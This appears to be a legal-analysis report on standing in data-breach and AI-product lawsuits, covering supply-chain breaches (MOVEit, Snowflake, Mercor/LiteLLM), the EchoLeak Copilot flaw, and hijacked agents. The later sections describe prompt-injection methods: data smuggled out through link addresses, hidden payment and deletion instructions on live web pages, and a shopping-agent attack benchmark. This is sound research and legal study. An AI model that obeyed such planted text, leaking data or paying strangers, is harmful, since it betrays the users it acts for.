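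Some plaintiffs wanted one judge to handle all the suits nationwide before trial, known as multidistrict litigation (MDL). In December 2025 the judicial panel that rules on MDL requests refused, except for the suits against TransUnion, which went to Illinois, because it saw separate attacks with separate facts. "Most of the complaints do not mention Salesforce," the panel wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Only TransUnion Cases Set to Merge Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025). In January 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California combined 13 of the suits against Salesforce. Salesforce moved to dismiss the combined complaint on 22 May, and the docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* listed a hearing for 29 October.

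### Blaming a company that did not hold the data

In a supplier breach, each defendant can blame someone else. The company the victim dealt with can say the flaw was in its supplier's software, the supplier can say it had never heard of the victim, and both can blame the criminal who carried out the breach.

These arguments are weaker at the standing stage than they sound. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that a defendant's conduct need not be the last step before the injury, and an injury can be traceable to several defendants at once. The criminal's role does not break the link either, at least for the company that held the data, because security exists to stop criminals. The Ninth Circuit took this view in 2018 in a suit against Zappos, an online shoe shop. The law firm Sandberg Phoenix summarises the ruling as finding that the customers' risk of identity theft was "fairly traceable" to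 Zappos's failure to prevent the breach. The decision binds federal trial judges in California, where the combined Salesforce case and most of the known suits against Mercor are.

But Zappos had lost its own customers' data from its own servers. Two larger groups of suits involve a supplier.

### MOVEit

MOVEit is a program for sending large files, made by Progress Software. In 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p found a flaw that let it send commands to the program's database, and it stole files from thousands of organisations. Many victims were several steps removed from Progress. For instance, a retired teacher's pension fund might have hired a company called PBI to check which members had died, and PBI used MOVEit, though the teacher had probably never heard of PBI or Progress.

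The federal suits went to Judge Allison Burroughs in Massachusetts as one MDL. In December 2024, in MDL Order No. 19, she largely rejected the defendants' attempt to end the suits for lack of standing. Massachusetts is in the First Circuit, so she had to follow *Webb*. In that case, a criminal had filed a false tax return in one plaintiff's name, and the First Circuit treated this as a reason to think the other plaintiff was at risk too. Cl0p's victims could make the same argument, because Cl0p had stolen the files deliberately and some of them had already suffered fraud.

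In July 2025 Judge Burroughs ruled on a set of test cases in the MOVEit litigation and let negligence claims proceed against every group of defendants (Hagens Berman, *Court Responds to Defendants' Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint*, 2025). She could not have done so if the plaintiffs lacked standing against any of those groups. One group is made up of businesses that had no contract with Progress and did not use MOVEit, but had only hired vendors. *MDL Order No. 34* (Levenson, 2026) addresses the plaintiffs' 2026 request that the court make these businesses disclose their own security practices and how they profited from the plaintiffs' data. A company two contracts away from the flaw may therefore spend years in litigation over it.

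### Snowflake

Snowflake stores data for other companies. Between about April and June 2024 a thief took data from the accounts of at least 165 of its customers, including 560 million Ticketmaster records. The thief mostly logged in with passwords stolen from the customers, so Snowflake, like Salesforce, said that nobody had broken into its platform.

The plaintiffs responded that Snowflake and its customers were jointly responsible for protecting the data under a "shared responsibility" model. They said that customers could have prevented the theft by requiring multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone as well as a password, and that Snowflake should have done more than advertise this setting. In October 2025 Judge Brian Morris in Montana held that the consumers had standing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach*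 (2025). He let claims under California, Montana and Massachusetts consumer statutes continue.

Ticketmaster argued that the stolen records held only contact details and similar information, too little to hurt anyone, but it lost its bid to end the suit. The judge also rejected several attempts to move the consumers' claims into private arbitration, according to *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (Grande, 2025). *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that parents and students in the Los Angeles school district, which had stored data with Snowflake, won the right to pursue the company for negligence although they had never chosen it.

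Two Snowflake customers had already settled, Advance Auto Parts for $10 million and Neiman Marcus for $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). The Neiman Marcus plaintiffs then permanently dropped their claims against Snowflake.

Snowflake is the closest precedent for the Salesforce case, because both companies blame stolen access and both courts follow the Ninth Circuit. But the Montana ruling does not bind Judge Corley, and the consolidation panel saw a difference between the two cases. It grouped the Snowflake suits because they all raised questions about Snowflake's own security practices, according to the Montana court's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*. Most of the complaints about Salesforce customers did not blame Salesforce. Lawyers could fix that in the combined complaint by identifying something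 Salesforce itself controlled, such as how long a token stays valid or how much data one connected app can download before an alarm goes off.

### Following one Mercor contractor's claim

Take a contractor who recorded an interview for Mercor in 2025 and let its software take screenshots while she worked. To get from Berrie AI's software to her injury, she has to describe five events:

1. She gave Mercor the recording and the screenshots.
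2. Mercor kept them on systems that used LiteLLM.
3. An attacker tampered with LiteLLM.
4. The attacker used that access to copy Mercor's files, including hers.
5. A criminal used or published her records, or is likely to.

Mercor can most easily dispute whether the thieves copied the contractor's files. Several terabytes may not be everything Mercor held, and *Holmes* suggests that other contractors' losses would not count as hers. A breach notice addressed to her would mostly settle the question, as would finding her interview in a sample that the thieves posted.

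Mercor can also argue that it used a popular library, as thousands of other companies did, and could not have known that someone had tampered with it. That may be a good defence to negligence, but it doesn't help Mercor much on standing. The contractor can reply that Mercor chose to keep face scans and screenshots where that library could access them. The court would consider later in the case whether a careful company would have done the same.

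Berrie AI never dealt with her and gave its software away. It will say that Mercor chose to install LiteLLM and decided what to connect it to. She can point to the MOVEit litigation, where the suits against Progress continued although most victims had never dealt with the company. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but she never accepted LiteLLM's licence, and a disclaimer is a defence, not a reason to deny standing. Whether a software maker owes strangers a duty of care is a separate and harder question.

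The claim against Delve is the weakest. An auditor doesn't write the code or store the files, so the contractor would have to argue that Mercor, or someone else in the chain, relied on Delve's approval and would otherwise have acted differently. In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court distrusted this kind of link, which depends on someone else's decision. The claim would be stronger if Delve had operational control over the company it audited, but auditors normally don't. Hausfeld's *Court denies motions to dismiss in PowerSchool Data Breach Litigation* reports that a California federal court let families sue Bain Capital, the private equity owner of the school software company PowerSchool, because they alleged that Bain had such control and made decisions that contributed to the breach.

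All three defendants can argue that the contractor's information had already leaked elsewhere. If a criminal opens a bank account in her name, any of several breaches might be responsible. In *Zappos*, the Ninth Circuit thought this possibility mattered more to proving causation and damages than to standing. The First Circuit was stricter in June 2026 with the woman who sued a hospital over a fraudulent phone account. The contractor has an unusual advantage because, while Social Security numbers have leaked from many places, hardly anyone else would have a recording of her Mercor interview or a screenshot of her work. If either turns up for sale, its source is fairly clear.

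On these facts she probably has standing to sue Mercor in California, and quite possibly Berrie AI. Her claim could still fail soon after a court finds standing. Inside Class Actions' *Standing Found but Negligence Fails* (2026) describes a May 2026 ruling in which a Michigan judge accepted that workers had standing to sue a staffing company after a ransomware attack, but dismissed their negligence claim because they had not adequately alleged causation. The judge left them free to try again. In a suit against Accellion, which like Progress supplied file-transfer software, the court approved a class of victims, but only for nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a wrong without compensating for a loss. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that the judge refused to widen the class even after the plaintiffs brought in a new damages expert.

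### The second attack on LiteLLM

The contractor might prefer a court order to money. She has a better argument for one than the *Holmes* plaintiffs did, because either the same attackers or others attacked LiteLLM again.

In May 2026 the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool that it used to run AI agents. It removed the file but never cancelled the key. In October an attacker used the key to get into the tool and found a token that gave control of LiteLLM's code. On 21 October LiteLLM's release system published a version containing software that stole login credentials. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), published on LiteLLM's own website, describes these events. The bad version was available from the main public library of Python software for only about two hours, but *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked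 key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate of 49,000 downloads.

Two compromises in seven months are good evidence of a continuing risk. The contractor would still need to show that Mercor keeps her files and runs LiteLLM in a way that could expose them again. An order against Berrie AI would not help her if Mercor had replaced LiteLLM.

People who lose data because of the October attack will have a simpler case against Berrie AI than the March victims do. The company has published an account of its mistake, so the October victims won't have to wait for internal documents to learn that an exposed key stayed active for months.

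### What the AI changes

The suits over the Mercor and Drift breaches are ordinary data-breach suits. The attackers stole tokens and tampered with a software package, and they did not have to fool a model in either breach. A judge could decide almost every issue without understanding language models, and the MOVEit and Snowflake rulings should apply with little adjustment.

The same is true of a newer suit against an AI vendor. Michal Komorski, a former Uber driver, uploaded his driver's licence to prove his identity. He alleges that in October 2026 someone used compromised credentials to reach drivers' licence images held by Fireworks AI, one of Uber's vendors. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) notes that his suit, filed on 17 November, names only Fireworks. Komorski may have left out Uber because its contracts with drivers have long sent disputes to arbitration.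 He never dealt with Fireworks and has no such contract with it. Having no direct dealings with a supplier makes traceability harder to show, but it can also help a plaintiff stay in court. Komorski lives in Illinois, where the Seventh Circuit's view of licence numbers would be a serious problem, but he sued in California.

AI does affect what thieves can take. Companies that train and test models collect material that an ordinary employer would have little reason to keep, such as hours of video and pictures of a worker's screen. People whose faces appear in stolen video can't change them the way they could replace a stolen card number. Courts that ask whether a harm resembles a traditional invasion of privacy should see the resemblance more easily when the stolen data is a screenshot of someone's computer than when it is a driver's licence number.

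AI tools also tend to hold access to many other systems. A chat agent needs the customer database, and a library like LiteLLM needs accounts with the companies that run the models. One theft can therefore spread to hundreds of businesses, some of which will have losses of their own. Within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attacker was testing stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use. If a thief runs those models, the account holder gets the bill. That is a much simpler injury for standing purposes than the contractor's, because the company has lost money and has an invoice to prove it.

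## A flaw with no known victim: the hackable Jeep and Microsoft Copilot

Researchers seem to have found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, before any criminal did. Companies use Copilot, an AI assistant, to search and summarise their own email and documents. Unlike the Mercor contractors, anyone who sued Microsoft over EchoLeak would have no known thief to point to, and would have to explain how a flaw that apparently leaked nothing had injured them. The closest precedents are suits about cars and computer chips.

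### EchoLeak

When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot first fetches emails and files that look relevant, including some text from outsiders. Aim Labs, a security research team, found that a single crafted email could make Copilot send confidential material to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how the email got past both Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and a safeguard that strips out links. Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that he had already seen the general method in a dozen products. In this method, hidden text makes the model put private data into the address of a link, and the data reaches the attacker's server when something opens that link.

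Aim Labs reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers published on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical. Customers did not need to do anything, and there was no evidence of malicious exploitation, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Microsoft says no attacker obtained sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

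If that is right, most people whose records Copilot could reach have no case. A client whose tax return stayed on the firm's server is in no better position than the people in *TransUnion* whose alerts never left the company. She can't ask a court to order a fix either, since Microsoft has already fixed the flaw. *Clapper* would be an obstacle for a firm that hired investigators in June 2025, because Microsoft had announced that customers were safe, and the spending would look like a precaution against a hypothetical harm.

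The firm's one other argument is that it paid too much for Copilot. Lawyers call this the overpayment theory. It holds that the buyer was injured at the moment of purchase, by paying more than an insecure product was worth, whether or not an attack ever followed.

### The Jeep on the highway

In July 2015 the magazine *Wired* reported that two researchers had remotely taken control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee while one of its journalists was driving it on a highway. They did this through uConnect, the car's built-in system for phone calls, navigation and music. The company Harman had designed uConnect, and Fiat Chrysler (FCA) had installed it in some of its 2013 to 2015 models. FCA immediately recalled the vehicles and offered a free software update. Federal regulators supervised the recall and concluded that the update removed the flaw.

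Four owners and lessees sued FCA and Harman that year for breach of warranty and consumer fraud. They said the cars were still dangerous because a hacker who got into uConnect could then reach the steering and brakes, and FCA had no quick way to send out further fixes. They also said they would have paid less or bought something else if they had known. midpage's *Brian Flynn v. FCA US* (2022) lists four theories of injury in the complaint, of which only overpayment survived the early rulings.

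The first judge, Michael Reagan, let them continue. The National Law Review reports that the recall was important to his decision, because it had led to more news stories about hackable Chryslers and a jury might infer that the cars had lost market value. By 2018 the Ninth Circuit had thrown out an almost identical suit against Toyota. Reagan stood by his ruling but admitted the conflict and invited the Seventh Circuit to settle it. The Seventh Circuit declined and gave no explanation. Reagan then approved classes of buyers in Illinois, Michigan and Missouri. They had more than 220,000 members, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2020), a group that usually sides with business.

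The plaintiffs' experts surveyed consumers about car features and calculated from the answers that each buyer had overpaid by between $5,478 and $8,701. Across 220,000 people, FCA faced potential damages of between $1.2 billion and $1.9 billion for a flaw it had already repaired free of charge.

Reagan retired, and in 2019 the case passed to Judge Staci Yandle of the Southern District of Illinois, who dismissed it in March 2020. The two sides had finished gathering evidence by then, so she could weigh it herself and did not have to accept the complaint's allegations as true. Her ruling in *Flynn et al v. FCA US LLC et al* (2020) relies heavily on the plaintiffs' concession that only one of 1.2 million vehicles had been hacked, by two highly trained people in a controlled setting. The plaintiffs' expert had listed safeguards that FCA could have added, but he also accepted that "vulnerabilities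 happen" and that having one does not make a product defective. Yandle agreed, writing that "there are no foolproof products." None of the plaintiffs had stopped driving their cars or sold them at a loss. She wrote that they had bargained for vehicles with an infotainment system and had received them.

The Seventh Circuit affirmed in July 2022 on narrower grounds. When a defendant disputes the facts of standing after discovery (the exchange of evidence between the parties), the plaintiff has to prove them. These plaintiffs had offered only legal arguments and Reagan's earlier rulings, as Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022) explains. They had the expert reports but did not use them to support standing until the appeal, which the judges called "far too late", according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Claims Based Upon Speculative Hacking Risk* (2022). The court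 also corrected the form of the dismissal, which Yandle had entered "with prejudice". That label is for final decisions on the merits, which a court without jurisdiction cannot make.

Inside Privacy describes standing as an effective defence for makers of connected products. *Flynn* supports that, but less strongly than its outcome suggests, because the Seventh Circuit never decided whether a consumer survey can prove overpayment. No one had properly presented one. The court's 2011 precedent is friendly to buyers. In that case, parents had bought Aqua Dots, a toy containing beads that poisoned children who swallowed them. The parents' own children were unharmed, but the court held that the parents were injured because they had paid more for the toy than they would have if they had known about the danger.

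### Cars that nobody had hacked

Helene Cahen and Merrill Nisam, the plaintiffs in the Toyota case, had less evidence than the Jeep owners. They could not name any vehicle hacked outside a controlled test, and there had been no recall. In *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2017), the Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that they lacked standing for every claim. The court found the risk of hacking speculative and the overpayment claim "not credible" as pleaded, because the plaintiffs had said their cars were worth less without giving any supporting facts.

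The Ninth Circuit indicated what might have been enough by quoting the trial judge's list. The owners could have shown an effect on the market, through a documented recall or a falling Kelley Blue Book value (the standard American guide to used-car prices), or a danger so immediate that they had to stop driving the cars and pay for something else. The court also repeated his observation that nearly every car on sale had wireless features that someone might hack. This matters to the price argument because if all cars share a weakness, it is hard to say what a car without it would have cost.

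Yandle used the same list in *Flynn*. The Jeeps had been recalled, but in her view the owners had not shown that the recall affected the cars' sale prices. A recall with a free and successful repair may even help the manufacturer, because the buyer ends up with the product they thought they had.

### Slower chips

In 2018 the public learned of Spectre and Meltdown, two ways of stealing data that affected processors from several manufacturers. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work, but traces can remain in its short-term memory, where a hostile program may be able to read them. Buyers sued Intel, Apple and AMD. All the suits failed, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissals.

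The chip buyers had a more tangible complaint than the car owners because the manufacturers' patches slowed their computers. In *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation* (2023), the Ninth Circuit ruled on the merits, which required it to accept that the buyers had standing. But it did not discuss standing, and later courts give little weight to a ruling on standing that nobody argued about.

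The buyers' fraud claim failed because the judges found that Intel had no duty to disclose the flaw. Under California law a seller who stays silent about a defect commits fraud only if it had a duty to speak, and the Ninth Circuit reads that duty as covering defects that are central to what the product does. In an earlier case, a seller did not have to disclose that its chocolate was made with child labour, because the chocolate was still edible, even though many customers would care. The judges applied the same reasoning to Intel. They accepted that security "may well be material to consumers", but the processors still worked as the brains of their computers. The buyers also sued over unfair business practices, for which California courts weigh the usefulness of a company's conduct against the harm. The judges were not persuaded that the harm from the patches slowing the machines outweighed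 the protection they gave.

Another group of buyers sued Intel after a related flaw, Downfall, came to light in August 2023. They had bought their chips after 2018, when Intel already knew about this kind of weakness, and they alleged that its patch cut performance on some tasks by up to half. They also cited a survey that put the loss in an affected computer's value at 85%. In *Smith v. Intel Corporation* (Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Haywood Gilliam called the fraud claims "a close call" but dismissed them, again because the chips still worked. He dismissed the negligence claim because California rarely allows negligence suits over a purely financial loss.

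The buyers rewrote their complaint to say that a processor's central function is to run several programs at once while keeping them separate. Gilliam rejected this argument too in *Smith v. Intel Corporation* (Northern District of California, 2025) and ended the nationwide claims under California law. Courthouse News reported that he let some claims under other states' laws survive, but only because Intel had not properly argued against them.

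### Paying too much

The overpayment theory requires that the buyer paid for security, that the product lacked it, and that the difference in price is a loss that has already happened. Courts have objected to all three parts.

Yandle reasoned that the Jeep owners had paid for a car with an entertainment system, not for security, and that the system worked. The reply is that people pay for safety without itemising it, as parents do when they buy a toy and assume it isn't poisonous. This is easier to prove when the seller made a promise about safety. In a suit over Evenflo booster seats, parents and grandparents said that the company had misrepresented its safety tests and the size of child that the seats would protect. Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Holds Alleged Overpayment Enough for Article III Standing* (2022) reports that the court accepted overpayment as an injury although no child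 had been hurt.

It is harder to show that the product lacked the security the buyer paid for, because all software has flaws. Nassihi, Mallow and colleagues, who defend manufacturers, report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) that the Fourth, Fifth and Eighth Circuits want evidence of an actual defect or harm. Yandle distinguished Aqua Dots on this ground, along with a Fifth Circuit case about side airbags that could go off without a crash. The plaintiffs' own airbags had not done so, but others of the same design had, so there was "no doubt" about the defect. A buyer could answer that the *Wired* demonstration was the same kind of proof, because it showed a real weakness that FCA had built into a whole line of cars, and that a product can be defective before anyone exploits the flaw. But a faulty airbag goes off by itself, whereas a hack requires someone skilled who wants to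 do it, and that difference helps FCA.

The most serious dispute is over whether overpayment is a present loss. Nassihi and colleagues argue that the theory would have courts presume a loss from an undisclosed risk when nearly everyone received a working product, and that buyers should have to prove that disclosure would have lowered the market price. On this view, overpayment is just the risk of future harm, which *Clapper* and *TransUnion* limit, relabelled as a present loss. The buyers can reasonably answer that the loss occurred when they paid. If a seller charges $100 for something worth $90, the buyer is $10 poorer that day, whatever a hacker does later.

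The plaintiffs' surveys are not very convincing about the size of the loss. If criminals hacked one of the 1.2 million Chryslers and caused $10 million of harm, the expected loss per car would be about $8, compared with $5,478 in the experts' lowest estimate. Drivers may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a frightening risk, but probably not several hundred times more. A survey that asks people to choose between a hackable car and a safe one also draws their attention to something that few of them would think about at a dealership. The true figure could still be above zero, and even a few dollars is enough for standing. But plaintiffs who ask for an implausible amount make it easier for a judge to doubt that there was any loss.

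In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) revived a suit by people who said that inaccurate lists of doctors had led them to pay inflated insurance premiums. The trial judge had found no injury. Two months later the court considered a case brought by Southwest passengers who had bought tickets while the airline was flying the Boeing 737 MAX 8, before regulators grounded the plane. According to Covington's *Overpayment Claims Don't Always Fly* (2026), the court reaffirmed in that case that the theory of overpayment as an injury has limits.

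### Straps that had not yet failed

The Ninth Circuit returned to the subject in March 2026, in a case against Simpson, which makes metal connectors, including hurricane straps, that builders embed in the foundations of houses. Homeowners had been in court since 2019 because they believed the straps would corrode long before they should.

In *Salhotra v. Simpson Manufacturing Company, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit unanimously held that they had no standing. Their statements that some straps had already failed were too vague to count, and they could not claim damages for what the court, quoting *TransUnion*, called a "mere risk of future harm". The harm was not imminent enough to justify a court order either. The panel also threw out the trial judge's ruling for Simpson on the merits, because the judge had no power to make it.

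The panel also upheld a penalty against the homeowners' lawyers, reported as $85,000 in Mealey's *9th Circuit Says Homeowners Lack Standing To Sue Anchor Maker, Affirms Sanctions* (2026). An early version of the complaint had not identified which products were in the plaintiffs' homes or when builders had installed them. Judge Sanchez dissented on the penalty, arguing that vagueness is a reason to dismiss a complaint but does not make it baseless.

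Caldwell and Batalden (2026), in *Revisiting TransUnion's Underused Standing Rule, 5 Years On*, note that federal courts have cited *TransUnion* more than 5,000 times but have seldom used its rule about damages. They add that the rule applies to every kind of damages claim, not only those about records or privacy. *Salhotra* applies it to a physical product. A homeowner with a strap that will probably rust is in much the same position as a Copilot customer whose assistant might have leaked data.

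The overpayment theory survives, however. The Ninth Circuit listed it separately and found only that these homeowners "failed to allege" it. A buyer who does allege it, with facts about prices, is not asking for damages for a future harm. *Salhotra*, *Cahen* and the Intel decision are not binding precedent. Microsoft has its headquarters in Washington state, which is in the Ninth Circuit, so a judge there would probably read all three closely but could depart from them.

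### A paid subscription

Suppose a firm pays $9,000 a month for an assistant like Copilot, at $30 for each of 300 employees. In June it learns that the vendor had known since January about a flaw like EchoLeak. If a well-informed customer would have paid 10% less, the firm lost $900 for every month it was overcharged. That loss is concrete, and the firm has invoices for the $9,000.

The firm lacks good evidence of the 10%. Nobody resells a subscription, so there is no equivalent of the Kelley Blue Book. The firm might show that the vendor cut its price after the news, that customers left for a rival, or that buyers routinely pay extra for a plan with stronger security. Its case would be stronger if it had switched products itself, because the cost of switching is the sort of expense the judges in *Cahen* had in mind. The insurance case is a useful comparison, since premiums are also regular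 payments for a service that may turn out to be worse than advertised. A few specific facts might get the firm past a motion to dismiss, but after *Flynn* it must have its expert's report ready, and cite it, when the vendor challenges the facts.

The firm would then face the same problem on which the chip buyers lost. An assistant that can leak email still summarises email, so a court following the Intel decision would probably say that the flaw was not central to its function and that the vendor had no duty to disclose it. The firm could argue that reading confidential files safely is the whole purpose of an office assistant. This argument is stronger than the chip buyers' was, but Gilliam's response to their second complaint suggests it might still fail.

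The firm could sue more easily over a false assurance than over silence. If the vendor told it in writing that outsiders' emails could not control the assistant, the firm wouldn't need to prove a duty to disclose, but it would have to show that it read the statement. The chip buyers cited an article by Intel's chief executive about a redesign that would protect customers, and failed because none of them claimed to have seen it. A company that sent the vendor a security questionnaire before buying would have much better evidence than someone who bought a laptop in a store.

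A plaintiff may not be able to complain about the months between a flaw's discovery and its fix. Vendors usually keep a flaw secret until they have a patch, because announcing it earlier would tell criminals where to look. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Ninth Circuit Avoids Vulnerability Disclosure Precedent Following Amicus Brief* describes how industry groups made this argument in the Intel case and influenced the trial judge's decision. Vendors have no similar excuse for leaving a known flaw unrepaired, so the length of the delay could matter.

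### A free one

Someone who uses a free assistant has no overpayment claim because they paid no money for it. They could argue that their data was a form of payment, but they would have to show that they gave up more of it than the service was worth, and it's difficult to see what evidence would prove that. Cahen and Nisam also complained that car makers collected data from their vehicles, but they lost that claim because they had not explained why the data was sensitive or could identify them.

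Free users can therefore sue only over injuries from an actual leak, or over the assistant itself reading their messages without permission, as the plaintiffs allege in *Thele v. Google*. Only paying customers can go to court before something goes wrong, even though the vendor may run the same flawed model for both groups and free users may have given it equally private material. The gap is wider in an office, where the employer pays for the subscription and the employees and clients whose information is at stake pay nothing.

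### A flaw that nobody can fully remove

OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have both warned that prompt injection may never go away. The chip buyers similarly argued that researchers would keep finding new attacks until Intel changed the hardware, according to a ruling in the District of Oregon. The Downfall buyers called their flaw incurable.

FCA could say that its patch had ended the problem, and regulators agreed. A vendor that patches its product against one malicious email while warning that others will get through cannot say the same, so a customer would have a better case for a court order, provided an attack on them was likely soon.

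The warning weakens an overpayment claim, though. A buyer who knew the product could be hijacked presumably considered that when deciding what to pay. And if every assistant has the weakness, no secure product exists to compare prices with, which was part of the problem in *Cahen*. The buyer can reply that they would have bought no assistant, or given it access to fewer files, which is believable from a hospital or a law firm.

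A general warning should not excuse a company from disclosing a specific flaw. Intel argued that buyers after 2018 already knew about Spectre and Meltdown. The court in Gilliam rejected this at the first stage, because the buyers were complaining that Intel had hidden its failure to fix the chips they bought. By the same reasoning, telling customers that no assistant is perfectly safe would not disclose a particular unfixed flaw in Copilot.

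Assistants also differ measurably in how often attacks on them succeed. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded against the weakest model seventeen times as often as against the most robust. A customer who paid for a model that the vendor had advertised as among the hardest to hijack, and got one that ranked near the bottom, can make an overpayment claim without arguing that a perfect product existed. The price of a more robust rival would give the court a starting figure for the overpayment.

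## Assistants that act or read without permission: hijacked agents and Thele v. Google

Copilot's customers would have trouble suing because, as far as anyone knows, the flaw never harmed them. A person whose AI agent pays a stranger can show the loss on a bank statement. When an assistant reads private email without permission, the company may have wronged the user, but the only record of it is probably on the company's servers.

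### Planted instructions on live websites

Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten live web pages on which the security company Forcepoint found instructions meant for AI systems. One page contains the instructions for the $5,000 PayPal payment that Khanna mentions, with the payment link, the amount and the steps for confirming it in a part of the page's code that browsers do not display. Another page has a visible command that would delete what looks like a backup folder.

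Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same payment instruction on two websites. It also found text meant to make agents buy a $45 pair of running shoes or sign up for a paid subscription. About 6% of the planted instructions in its data were aimed at unauthorised payments, 14% at destroying data, and 29%, the largest share, only at making the AI produce nonsense.

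Neither company names anyone who lost money or files. Sewani thinks the exact amount and steps show that the author meant the PayPal text to work. The account name, "shiftypumpkin", suggests that the text could also be a joke. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of the public web. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google mostly found individual site owners running experiments or pranks, though malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

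Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. An agent that opened 50 random pages a day would come across one roughly every seven years. The 13 models the researchers tested obeyed such instructions at most 8% of the time. The search only caught familiar wording, so the true number of pages is probably higher, and attackers can lure agents to their own pages. Still, these figures would make it hard for someone who has lost nothing to show that a theft is imminent.

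### Who pays when a shopping agent goes wrong

In *Who Pays the Price*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test that sorts attacks by whom they harm. An agent receives an ordinary task in a working copy of an online shop. The attackers can change only what a real customer or seller could change, such as reviews, ratings and product details. Some attacks harm the user, for example through an unwanted purchase or a leaked address. Others harm the shop itself, or a competing seller through a distorted review or a cancelled order.

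The researchers wrote 22 attacks and adapted each to 12 types of product, making 264 cases. They ran every case three times on each of four agents, for a total of 3,168 runs. Each agent paired one of two agent programs with either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen of the attacks hid instructions in the shop's content, while the other nine altered the user's own request as a comparison.

The hidden attacks succeeded between 42% and 69% of the time, depending on the agent. Attacks on sellers worked most often, in 57% to 60% of runs, and attacks on users worked in about half. When an attack targeted the user, the agent still did the user's task properly in more than four runs out of five. A shopper could therefore get the right product and never notice that the agent had also given away her address. The paper also finds that attacks nearly always harm the shop, but this is less informative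 because it counts every attack on a user or seller as an attack on the shop.

These rates are far above the 3% in the Gray Swan competition, but the competition's total includes every failed attempt, while Wang and colleagues kept only attacks that they had refined in trial runs. Their models also date from 2025. Better agents will not necessarily be safer, because some of the attacks failed before the agent had reached the planted text. One agent program made the unwanted purchase in 97% of runs when it started at that text, but in 71% when it had to find its own way there from the homepage.

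### An agent sends $5,000

Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to find a second-hand sofa. The agent opens a page with a hidden payment instruction and sends $5,000 from her PayPal account to a stranger. Losing money is the clearest kind of concrete harm, so she has an injury. She would also have one if the agent had deleted her family photographs, though her claim of injury would be weaker if she restored them from a backup in ten minutes.

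She could try to trace the loss to several companies, and each will probably argue first that she caused it herself by installing the agent, linking her PayPal account and perhaps switching off the confirmation step. *Clapper* gives this argument some support, since plaintiffs cannot create standing by choosing to spend money. But she did not choose this payment, just as a driver who gives a parking attendant her keys has not chosen to lose the car. The companies' argument would be much stronger if the agent had shown her the payee and amount and she had clicked "confirm".

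The deployer, the company that offered her the agent, is the most natural defendant. It decided whether the agent needed approval for a large payment and whether the agent could pay someone she had never paid before. Like Zappos, it cannot easily blame the criminal. Its contract may send her claim to arbitration instead of court, but that doesn't change whether she has an injury.

The company that made the underlying model is a step further removed from the victim, roughly where Progress stood in the MOVEit litigation. The victim can argue that the company's model treated a stranger's text as an instruction. The model maker can reply that the deployer decided what to show the model and what to let it do, and there is evidence that such choices matter. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed planted instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a web page as plain text,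 but only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. The choice of model matters too, but its effect varies between agent programs. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash made attacks succeed 27 percentage points more often in one of the two programs that Wang and colleagues tested, and less than one point more often in the other.

This mixture of causes should not stop her from suing both companies, because an injury can be traceable to several defendants. The mixture would matter more at trial, where an expert would struggle to say how much of the loss the model caused.

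Her link to whoever wrote the text is the most direct, if she can find out who that is. In about four-fifths of the cases that Khodayari and colleagues found in their main sample, the site's own operator had put the text there. In the rest, outsiders had posted it in things like job advertisements and comments. She could argue that the site should have filtered what outsiders posted, but a federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, generally protects websites from liability for other people's posts. That protection is a defence and does not affect her standing.

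### Asking for the money back

A refund would be quicker than any of these suits. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts, the bank or payment service bears most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer if the customer reports it promptly. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The woman never agreed to pay a stranger and got nothing for her $5,000.

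Her problem is an exception for anyone the customer has given a card, a login or some other means of access. The official commentary on the rule gives the example of a relative or co-worker who spends more than the customer allowed. The customer bears that loss unless they had already told the bank to stop accepting the person's transfers. PayPal could argue that the agent, or the company behind it, is in the same position as the co-worker.

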